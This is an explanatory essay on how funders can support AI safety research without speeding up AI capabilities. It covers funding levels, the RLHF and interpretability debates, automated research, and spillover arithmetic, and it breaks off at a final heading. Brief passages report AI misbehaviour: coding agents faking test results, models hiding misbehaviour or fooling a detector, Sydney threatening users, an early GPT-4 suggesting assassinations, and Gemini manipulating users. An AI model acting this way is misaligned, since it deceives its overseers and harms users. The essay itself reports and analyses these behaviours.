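# Funding AI safety research without funding AI capabilities

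## The funder's problem and the money involved

AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems could do. Foundations, governments, private donors and AI companies pay for it. Some of it also helps companies build more powerful systems. Many funders support safety research because they worry about such systems, so they would like to fund it without also funding work that advances them. But when they review an application, it is often hard to tell what the project will end up advancing.

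Suppose a university group asks a foundation for $800,000 over two years to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, follow instructions more reliably. The team would collect cases in which a model ignored or misread an instruction, train the model on corrected versions, and count how often it still failed on instructions it hadn't been trained on. Open Philanthropy has invited similar work. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, in grants that would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. One reason the foundation gave was that developers had so far failed to build models that reliably follow their safety specifications.

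Training a model to follow instructions can improve both its safety and its commercial value. If someone lets a model run commands on a computer and tells it never to delete files without asking, the model will break that rule less often if the training works. The same training makes the model better at customers' jobs, such as writing a program or sorting invoices, so its developer can charge more for it. A model that follows instructions is also not necessarily safe. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and gave names and reasons.

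The foundation could therefore be paying for fewer accidents, a better commercial product, or a model that helps criminals more readily. It could also be paying for nothing new, since AI companies have strong reasons to fund this work themselves. Reading the proposal more closely won't settle the matter, because the team promises that the model will follow a higher share of instructions, and the value of that depends on which instructions they are and who later uses the method.

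### Terms

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more tasks, or do them better or more cheaply. An example is a method for training the same model with half the computing power. Safety research, however, is defined by its aim rather than its effect. Much of the funder's trouble comes from this mismatch, because a researcher can sincerely aim at safety and produce a result whose main effect is a stronger model.

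Alignment research is part of safety research. Guest and colleagues define alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation within the British government, uses a wider definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, under which the system should also avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight and control. The instruction-following project is alignment research under the narrower definition, whatever its effect on risk, but under the wider one the applicants would have to explain how it serves these additional aims.

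Much safety research is not about alignment. Control evaluations, which Open Philanthropy listed among its favourite topics, test whether a developer's monitoring and restrictions would hold even if several models worked together to get round them. Robust unlearning, also on the list, tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a model, for instance about virology.

In other fields, "dual use" describes things that serve both peaceful and harmful ends. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), a grant call from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, uses the term in this sense to describe hacking skills, which a defender can use to find and patch a flaw and an attacker can use to exploit it. In AI safety funding, the term more often describes a result that serves both safety and capabilities.

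In one of the 60 projects that UK AISI chose, for example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The Stanford method, Energy Conserving Descent, follows a known probability distribution, so developers might one day use it to steer training towards well-behaved solutions. The team will also test whether changing one component of the model makes training converge faster and improves performance, both of which capabilities researchers also want.

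If the change works and companies adopt it, their gain is a capabilities spillover, meaning the contribution a safety project makes to capabilities. Many writers call this a capabilities externality. UK AISI assessed every submission for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, but its listed criteria did not include spillover.

Differential progress is progress that advances safety more than capabilities. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the account of a small charitable fund, gives a good example. The research group FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused the same request when someone made it directly. After FAR.AI disclosed the finding, Google built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage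 points. That work seems unlikely to help a developer build a more powerful model.

The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper on threats to the survival of humanity. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence how fast technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. He advised slowing down the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defences in place before many independent actors had the means of attack.

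That advice assumes that people can tell the protective technology from the dangerous one, but in AI a single training method may be both. Guest and colleagues therefore argue that society should want a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities. They advise funders acting in the public interest to favour alignment work that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to the usefulness it adds, mainly because companies already pay for usefulness. Risk reduction and usefulness have no common unit, so a grantmaker has to judge the ratio rather than calculate it.

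### Who pays for safety research

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which distributes mainly the fortune of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field). The foundation is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including global health.

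These are commitments that will be paid out over several years. The foundation's biggest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $52 million of this as conditional on hiring and the need for computing power.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, is the most convenient source for most of the other private funders. Its compiler describes many of the numbers as best guesses from public information.

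| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Its own figures |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Mostly advises large donors on where to give |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M | Owns a large stake in OpenAI; its programme also covers biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Swiss nonprofit; also funds work on cooperation between AI systems |
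| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Money from the investor Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Academic research |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $3M a year | no separate estimate | Grants of $5,000 to $200,000, often to individuals |

The bulletin's figures for all eleven funders add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, against roughly $550 million for 2025. Both totals count some money twice, because funders also give through one another. One of the eleven, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation Schmidt Sciences, funds safety research, but its wider AI portfolio leans towards broadly beneficial AI and accelerating capabilities, according to the bulletin.

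Government money is smaller and comes in rounds. UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which has given £27 million from public, private and charitable backers to 60 projects, chosen from more than 800 applications, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. A separate Challenge Fund, described in UK AISI's *Grants*, pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project and is meant for research that would not happen without the money. In October 2026 the institute received a further £120 million for its own testing and research, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

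AI companies give to outside researchers too, in modest amounts. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the project's total. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies, closed its most recent call for proposals in January 2025. Thinking Machines Lab offers grants of up to $50,000 in credits for its own training service. The companies probably contribute more through their in-house safety research. OpenAI says it invests heavily in such work but gives no figure, so the true total for safety research could be well above $1.8 billion.

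### What companies spend on capabilities

Capital spending on data centres is the usual but crude proxy for what companies spend on capabilities. The latest guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft adds up to $720–740 billion for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the year's total at nearly three times the level of two years ago. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's share-sale filing. Part of this overlaps with the cloud companies' capital spending, because Anthropic rents capacity from them.

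None of these sums measures capabilities research alone. Much of the capacity will serve paying customers, some will run safety experiments, and the capital figures exclude researchers' salaries. The four companies' total capital spending is about 400 times the bulletin's total for safety. If only a tenth of it counted as capabilities work, that would still be about 40 times the safety total.

A safety funder spends too little to make a noticeable difference to capabilities through dollars alone, but the ideas it funds could, because an idea is worth more when more money is already behind the systems that use it. Suppose a $1 million safety project found a way to train models with 1% less computing power. If a tenth of the four companies' capital spending went on training, the saving would be worth about $730 million a year. Most safety projects produce nothing like this, so a funder's risk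 comes from a few unusual grants.

Those grants become harder to avoid as a funder's spending grows. Guest and colleagues point out that a funder who takes the projects with the best ratio first will then move on to projects with a lower ratio. Coefficient Giving's commitments have risen about sixfold in two years, and it has also sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the lead investigator. The foundation approved one grant, $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Although it still expects to turn down many good proposals, doubtful cases are likely to become more common while grantmakers spend less time on each one.

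More money may follow, much of it from the success of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That figure covers all causes, not only AI safety. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of established donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz also depends on AI. If so, budgets for safety research will tend to rise and fall with the AI industry.

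### Three positions

Guest and colleagues believe that funders can separate safety work from capabilities work well enough. They grant that the same techniques often reduce risk and add usefulness, and that some alignment efforts may advance capabilities more than safeguards. They propose that funders examine each effort before paying for it, using outside experts and formal attempts to find its flaws, and consider sharing dual-use findings only with groups that work on reducing risk. Guest and colleagues expect public-interest support for alignment to be highly beneficial if funders take these precautions. The paper dates from 2023, when budgets were far smaller, and its confidence rests more on argument than on any record of funders who tried this approach.

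The opposite view is that screening cannot separate safety research from capabilities research. A developer can sell a model only if it does roughly what people want, so whatever makes models controllable also makes them worth building. This argument applies well to the instruction-following proposal but poorly to FAR.AI's manipulation tests. A subtler version applies even to research that adds nothing to a model's abilities. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but not safe enough for the release to be good for society. A funder persuaded by this might instead support policy work, or the proposal to pay researchers to stop or pause.

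Others regard the overlap as harmless or even welcome. Those who call it harmless point to the fortyfold or 400-fold gap in spending, an argument with the weakness already described. Those who welcome it argue that safety researchers need to work on the most capable systems, close to the people who build them. OpenAI argues that responsible development requires safety work "tightly integrated with model building and deployment", because gradual release reveals problems early. OpenAI sells these models, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Its argument also covers only part of the field. In the same announcement, the company says that the big laboratories have no comparative advantage in many useful kinds of inquiry, and gives that as a reason to pay outsiders. A funder's choice among these positions depends heavily on how much of safety research rises and falls with general capability,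 which researchers have tried to measure with benchmarks.

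## Tracing how safety research speeds up capabilities

Benchmarks can show whether safety and capability scores rise together, but not how a safety grant ends up helping someone build a more powerful model. Guest and colleagues describe four ways this can happen, each of which would look different to a funder and sometimes go unnoticed. Safety work can make existing systems more useful or produce technical insights that capabilities researchers use. Capabilities researchers can also get money meant for safety, and warnings about AI can persuade people that it is worth building.

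### The four routes

Safety research makes systems more useful partly because the same technique often both reduces risk and improves the product, as in the instruction-following project. A developer who believes a system has become less risky will also release it more widely. Regulation can add to the effect. In 2023 several jurisdictions were considering rules that would require companies to explain certain AI decisions, and research into how models reach their outputs could help companies comply.

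More useful systems then speed up capabilities research in two ways. They earn more, so the developer can pay for a larger training run, and competitors who see the revenue invest as well. Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and shifted its attention sharply towards AI products. Researchers also use AI systems to build the next ones, for example to write code or prepare training data. A funder watching for this would see a grantee's method appear in a developer's technical reports or product announcements, but not how much extra revenue it brought in, because developers sell whole models.

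Technical insights are easier to trace, because researchers who publish usually cite the work they build on. A funder can look up which capabilities papers cite a grantee's work and read how they use it. This works less well for the largest developers, which keep many of their training methods secret.

The other two routes are mislabelled projects and public discussion of risk. An applicant can describe a capabilities project as safety research, and the funder may discover this only when the results turn out to be higher scores on general tasks. Public discussion of AI risk can attract people who want to build it, since most arguments that AI could be very dangerous include the claim that it could be very powerful. Guest and colleagues note that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were all founded partly because of worries about large-scale risk. Former grantees might join such companies or start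 new ones, or officials might quote safety researchers' warnings to justify a national AI programme. Grants for advocacy and training are more likely to have these effects than grants for technical work.

Guest and colleagues expect two of these effects to be small. Many people already work on capabilities deliberately, so accidental insights from safety research should add little, and AI's potential power would get plenty of attention without safety researchers. They don't say the same about usefulness. Better alignment can also do harm without advancing capabilities, because a model that reliably obeys its operator will also obey a malicious operator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise this risk.

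### Usefulness: the dispute over RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict text, and usually trains it first on good answers that people have written. The model then produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r. In the standard version, the scores should satisfy

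P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A scores one point higher. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise the language model tends to learn to produce strange answers that score well but read badly.

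People who worried about advanced AI did much of the work of making reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) practical. Paul Christiano, who was one of them, describes this history in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and began working on it at OpenAI in 2017. Dario Amodei, then his manager and now the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for using real human judgements rather than simulated ones. An early attempt with language models that year didn't look promising. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, and its next paper brought the method close to what a product needed. Some of the team then applied it to OpenAI's commercial models.

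OpenAI used RLHF in ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and later in GPT-4. The method taught these models to refuse harmful requests and also made them better at nearly everything customers wanted. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an undated guide that encourages capabilities researchers to take an interest in alignment, calls RLHF the most prominent example of alignment work that also improves capabilities.

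Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended the RLHF research, arguing that nobody could study how RLHF fails until someone had built it and that more ambitious proposals need the same ingredients. One of them is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess work that would otherwise be too hard to check. Christiano also argued that RLHF mattered little to revenue at the time, since developers could get nearly the same results by training a model to imitate good answers. It would matter more as models improved, but by then someone else would almost certainly have developed it. Christiano expects accidental capabilities gains from safety research to be a small share of the total, because safety researchers are few, they aren't trying to speed up capabilities, and each extra person adds less in a crowded field.

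Christiano also doubts that holding back useful alignment methods would delay AI progress much, because people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would be more abrupt once they caught up. Christiano thinks most effective safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. A commenter objected that a delay would still help if people used it to agree not to rush, and that more advanced AI helps reckless developers too.

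The sharpest disagreement is in the comments below Christiano's post on LessWrong, a forum run by Oliver Habryka. Habryka considered RLHF almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, a model from 2020. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that it brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also cited an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to the chat interface, the easy access and a better underlying model. He argued that the public had failed to notice how far language models had come, and would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

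Habryka's and Christiano's numerical estimates were closer than they first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2–5%, and Christiano accepted that. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that the new money went more directly into building the most powerful systems and that more companies were now competing. RLHF accounts for only part of either estimate. Habryka credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, while Christiano guessed that all of their own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Neither had data on what investors would otherwise have done.

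Comparing two OpenAI models comes close to testing whether imitation would have worked as well as reinforcement learning. text-davinci-002 learned by imitating answers that reviewers rated highly, while text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, was also trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons in which the newer model had a real but modest advantage. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, which could explain some of that advantage.

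The other comparison favours Habryka. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users in early 2023. Habryka thought that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF, and that the result was not a viable product. But this account of the training was an outsider's guess. Sydney also repeated itself far more than earlier models without RLHF did, so Microsoft may have trained it badly. Both comparisons could be right. Average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it, and a company that cares about its reputation may value RLHF mainly for those cases.

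It is harder to say what would have happened without the safety researchers. Habryka pointed out that no capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT except Anthropic, which had many of the same staff. DeepMind had in fact trained a chatbot called Sparrow with RLHF by September 2022, but Irving was a senior author of that work, so it supports Habryka's broader point. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was motivated by safety too. Other developers adopted the method quickly after ChatGPT succeeded, but they were copying a visible success, so their speed is weak evidence of when they would have found it alone. A delay of months or a few years seems more plausible than no delay, because the method became so valuable as models improved.

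Another commenter objected to Christiano's defence that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers had achieved nothing, and if not, they had done harm. Christiano replied that changing when or how something happens matters, and that the harm has to be weighed against the benefit. This answers the objection, but if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work did less good as well as less harm. The benefit of having RLHF early depended on what researchers did with the extra time, and Christiano concedes that this went worse than planned. Debate and related methods needed models roughly a hundred times larger than expected. Safety researchers could perhaps have left RLHF to others and worked on something else in the meantime.

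Christiano thinks the better argument for harm is that safety-minded people helped train large language models in the first place. If he is right, a funder who looked only at the RLHF papers would have missed the larger effect, which came from the researchers' other work at the same company.

### Insights: the dispute over interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output. Researchers in its mechanistic branch try to work out, component by component, which algorithms the model has learned. Safety researchers hope to use interpretability to detect deception, such as when a model gives an answer that it internally represents as false. But understanding why a design works may also help engineers build a better one.

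The most discussed example concerns long texts. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare every token (a word or part of a word) with every other. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about a million comparisons, and a text of 100,000 takes about ten billion. In December 2022, a paper known as H3 proposed replacing most of the attention with a mechanism that needs less computation. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post that examines the paper as a possible spillover, traces part of its inspiration to Anthropic's research on induction heads, components that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If "Ms Okafor" appears early in a text, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" when "Ms" appears again. H3 used this finding to sketch how attention solves a similar puzzle called associative recall,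 in which a model is given pairs of symbols and then has to complete one of them.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) extended this approach in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They used a set of small puzzles, each of which took a few minutes at most to run, to find where less computationally demanding designs fell short of attention. Performance on associative recall gave some indication of how well a design would learn from ordinary text, so the team could discard weak designs without a full training run. The resulting design, Hyena, needed 20% less computing power to train than a transformer of the same quality on texts of 2,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens it ran 100 times as fast as highly optimised attention, according to the paper's abstract.

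Poli and colleagues wrote that their work on Hyena "would not have been possible" without earlier research. Guest and colleagues quote this as evidence that interpretability can advance capabilities. In the full sentence, Poli's team thanks three groups of researchers: those who built earlier long-text models, those who improved the mathematical operation that Hyena uses instead of attention, and, last, those who studied the mechanisms of transformers. The team's account of the design process suggests that interpretability made a real but limited contribution. It helped to show which puzzles were worth testing, while the architecture came mostly from signal processing and from models like H3.

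The case study's author doubted that either paper would bring powerful AI much closer. A commenter went further, replying that researchers had credited interpretability with other advances but none had contributed to the best models, and that few ideas of this kind still work when developers scale them up. The commenter added that an idea that did work at scale could have a very large effect, so a few failures prove little.

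That exchange dates from 2023, and later events have weakened the reply. By the end of that year, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had interviewed Michael Poli and Tri Dao, who both worked on Hyena, about newer designs called StripedHyena and Mamba. Mamba borrows from H3, and companies including Nvidia and IBM have since released models that combine it with attention. Work that interpretability helped to inspire has therefore reached commercial products. Nobody has shown how much of Mamba's success comes from research on induction heads, and the share could easily be close to zero.

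Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, made a more general argument in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He guessed that interpretability research was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he argued that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make a strategic difference, they would find serious capabilities improvements first. He thought they would have to stop publishing before that happened, and share their results only within a network of people who had promised not to use them to build stronger systems. Soares still supported interpretability research, and thought keeping direct capabilities work private was far more urgent than keeping interpretability work private.

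One reader pointed out that interpretability is partly software, which improves when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it, so secrecy would slow its progress. This reader would rather capabilities arrive six months earlier with tools that let everyone inspect their models than six months later without them. Others noted that interpretability had little record of improving either capabilities or alignment. Soares had expected this at that stage, so it doesn't count against the warning.

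People also disagree about whether alignment or capabilities research gains more from a typical insight. In the discussion of H3, a critic of interpretability reasoned that alignment is harder and has fewer researchers, so capabilities researchers will make more use of any new understanding. The critic recommended studying narrower subjects that matter mainly for alignment, such as how a model represents its values. Someone else answered that capabilities may be easier precisely because there are many ways to improve them, so one more way adds little, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be very valuable. This reply is good for ordinary insights but weaker for a rare discovery that removes an obstacle on which everyone else is stuck, and such discoveries could become more likely as funders expand the field.

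More recently, companies have deliberately used interpretability for its practical benefits. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote about it mainly as a safety issue, but also noted that companies can't use opaque models where the law requires them to explain their decisions. Better interpretability would open those markets, so it can increase a developer's revenue even if it never leads to a better architecture.

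Goodfire, a company that develops and sells interpretability tools, wants to use them to control training. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in early 2026, explains the plan using the example of a text in which someone solves arithmetic problems while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire's tools split each adjustment to the model into components with labels that people can read, so a developer could keep the arithmetic and drop the pirate talk. If the developer just blocks the unwanted component, the model finds another way to learn the same thing, but Goodfire reports having algorithms that avoid this for relatively simple behaviours.

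Goodfire expects two benefits. Developers could check what a model is learning from each example and remove unwanted lessons, which would help with alignment. Models could also learn from written comments, which carry far more information than a choice between two answers, so they would need fewer examples. The second benefit is a capabilities gain, and the company hopes for a "dramatically better return to scale".

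Goodfire's early evidence concerns hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact. Its researchers trained a detector to recognise hallucinations from a model's internal activity, then used it as a source of reward in training. A model trained this way might learn to fool the detector instead of becoming more truthful, but Goodfire reports that the detector kept working through billions of tokens of training because the researchers ran it on a frozen copy of the model. Fewer hallucinations would make a model both safer and easier to sell. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, two of the company's leaders described the techniques as immature and agreed that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet. Goodfire also says it isn't trying to build superintelligence through AI systems that improve themselves.

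The larger efficiency gains are still only promised, but Goodfire's plan weakens the argument that spillover from interpretability is incidental and therefore small. The company wants to judge interpretability tools by whether they make training produce the desired results, so anyone who improves a tool by that measure also improves how developers train models. Goodfire already uses sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can label. A funder who paid for better public versions would help Goodfire and any developer that copied its approach.

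### Automated research

When Guest and colleagues wrote, AI systems gave only modest help with AI research, so a safety technique that made models more useful sped up capabilities mainly by bringing in money. AI now does much more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Alphabet that AI generates half of Google's new code, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. A more useful model can therefore directly speed up the development of its successor, even if customers never pay for it.

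Alignment grants can contribute to this in a way that was less important in 2023. A coding agent that fakes its test results, or forgets half its instructions during a long experiment, is a poor research assistant. A safety project that fixes these faults reduces the risk of accidents and also lets developers hand over longer tasks with less checking. The foundation's instruction-following project would now have this effect as well as the commercial one.

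Funders also pay for research tools. Suppose a foundation gives a safety group $2 million to build an agent that runs alignment experiments overnight. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and the agent would need to handle most of these steps. It would write code, start training runs, detect crashes and chart the results. Very little of that is specific to safety, so a capabilities team could give the agent a different goal and start using it the same day. If the safety group released the code publicly, the foundation might see outside teams copy or adapt it, but it would probably never learn what a company did with it internally.

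Capabilities teams may even gain more from such a tool than the safety group it was meant for. An automated researcher works best when it can try many ideas and score each one, and capabilities research has plenty of clear scores. Safety is harder to measure, as Chan and colleagues point out, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour. People then have to do more of the work. If the agent can take over a share f of a team's work and does that share s times as fast, the whole team speeds up by a factor of

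1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose the agent is five times as fast, and can do 80% of a capabilities team's work but only 50% of a safety team's. The capabilities team would then work 2.8 times as fast and the safety team 1.7 times as fast. These shares are invented. Chan and colleagues found little data on the consequences of automation and consider it unclear whether safety teams gain as much as others. They recommend that companies survey their staff and test AI systems separately on safety and capabilities tasks. Controlled trials, in which some researchers work with AI help and others without it, would give better evidence but take much more effort.

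Automation could also favour safety. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents leave detailed logs, which makes their work easier to audit than a person's, and that companies can monitor agents continuously in ways that employees would not accept. Researchers who no longer write routine code would have more time to oversee the agents, though Chan and colleagues concede that these researchers might spend that time on capabilities instead.

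Companies are already building general research agents with far more money than any safety funder has. A grant to build another would probably speed up capabilities very little, because somebody else would have built it anyway, as Christiano argues about RLHF. It would also add little to safety, unless safety researchers couldn't use the companies' agents. Safety researchers are more likely to lack tools that companies have less reason to build, such as a reliable test of whether an automated researcher has made a model safer or only taught it to look safer.

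## Weighing a grant's benefit against its spillover

A rough calculation can help a funder decide how much spillover to tolerate. Suppose the world spends $500 million a year on safety research and $100 billion on capabilities research. A $1 million grant adds 0.2% to the year's safety effort. If a tenth of the grant's value spills over, it also advances capabilities as much as $100,000 of ordinary capabilities spending would, which is 0.0001% of that field's total. The percentage increase in safety effort is 2,000 times the percentage increase in capabilities effort.

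The size of the grant makes no difference to this ratio. If S is yearly spending on safety, C is yearly spending on capabilities, and k is the fraction of a project's value that spills over, then

benefit / spillover = C / (k × S)

Even if the project's whole value spilled over, the ratio would still be 200. The ratio falls as safety budgets grow, because each extra million is a smaller share of existing safety funding. If safety spending is $1.8 billion and capabilities spending is a tenth of the four big technology companies' capital spending, the ratio at k = 0.1 is about 400.

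This covers ordinary spillover but not rare breakthroughs. Suppose the project might discover a method that speeds up all capabilities research by 1% for a year, which would be worth $1 billion. The expected harm is the chance of this discovery multiplied by 1%. At a 20% chance, the expected harm is 0.2%, the same as the benefit. At a 1% chance, the benefit is 20 times the expected harm.

The break-even point depends on the size of the grant, because a small grant can produce as powerful an idea as a large one. A $50,000 grant adds only 0.01% to safety effort, so it breaks even at a 1% chance of the same discovery. The break-even point is also lower for a more important discovery. If nobody else would have found the method for five years, the $1 million grant breaks even at a 4% chance.

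Habryka's estimates of ChatGPT's effect on AI investment imply that RLHF caused a speed-up of roughly 1%. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano guessed that a lasting 2–5% rise in investment would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and a rise in a single year by less than a week. A funder considering a $1 million proposal can therefore ask whether it has a one-in-five chance of speeding up AI as much as RLHF did, which very few proposals have.

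### Whether equal percentages matter equally

The calculation treats 1% more capabilities effort as exactly as bad as 1% more safety effort is good. One way to justify this is to measure both in time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster development leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. If dangerous systems arrive a day sooner, the safety field loses a day's work. The $1 million grant adds 0.2% of a year's work, or about 17 hours of the whole field's time, so a speed-up that brings dangerous systems forward by 17 hours cancels out the benefit.

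This only works if progress rises in proportion to effort, which it probably doesn't. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. The pace of capabilities research rises with the square root of its computing power. Halving that power would delay the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress by only 4.1 months, partly because the laboratory keeps adding chips. Safety research has diminishing returns too. Doubling its computing power speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, since half of the learning comes from work that needs no dedicated computing power, such as studying models already in use.

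These two effects roughly cancel out. In Gan's main comparison, capabilities research has 50% of the computing power and safety research has about 15%. Giving safety another percentage point reduces the danger by 25% more if it comes from capabilities research than if it comes from customers, so slowing capabilities by one point is worth a quarter as much as adding one point to safety. But one point is 2% of the capabilities budget and almost 7% of the safety budget, so cutting the capabilities budget by 1% is worth about 85% as much as raising the safety budget by 1%. Treating equal percentage changes as equally valuable is a decent approximation here, although Gan assumed many of the model's parameters, and computing power inside one company is not the same as grant money.

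Soares thinks a speed-up does far more harm than this. In *A note about differential technological development*, he rejects the common argument that a project is good on balance if it advances alignment more than capabilities. He objects that adding people doesn't speed up some research. In his toy example, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can do 900 of these in parallel, but the other 100 consist of four tasks that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves too little time for those four tasks, even if the same project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

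The example depends heavily on its dates. If powerful AI is five years away, nobody will finish a 25-year task with or without the speed-up, unless AI systems can do much of the work. Capabilities research may also contain tasks that extra people can't speed up. In that case, ordinary spillover would barely change the date powerful AI arrives, and the harm would come mainly from a rare insight that shortens one of those tasks. Soares's argument therefore supports worrying about breakthroughs more than it supports avoiding every project with some spillover.

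A grant's benefit can also be smaller than it looks. *Notes on risk compensation* formally models how a laboratory might respond to safety work by taking more risk, just as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. The added risk can cancel some or all of the benefit, or even exceed it. Suppose a company will accept a 5% chance of a serious accident. If researchers halve the risk of every system it could build, the company can build a more capable one and return to 5%. Safety work can backfire when it leads a cautious company to build a system it otherwise wouldn't have built.

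A funder can adjust the calculation for these doubts. If risk compensation cancels half of the benefit, the $1 million grant breaks even at a 10% chance of a 1% speed-up instead of 20%. If speed-ups also matter ten times as much as equal percentages imply, the break-even chance falls to 1%. The ratio for ordinary spillover would fall from 2,000 to 100, which is still in the grant's favour. Ordinary spillover would become a serious reason to refuse only if companies cancelled nearly all of the benefit.

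### The donor who refused

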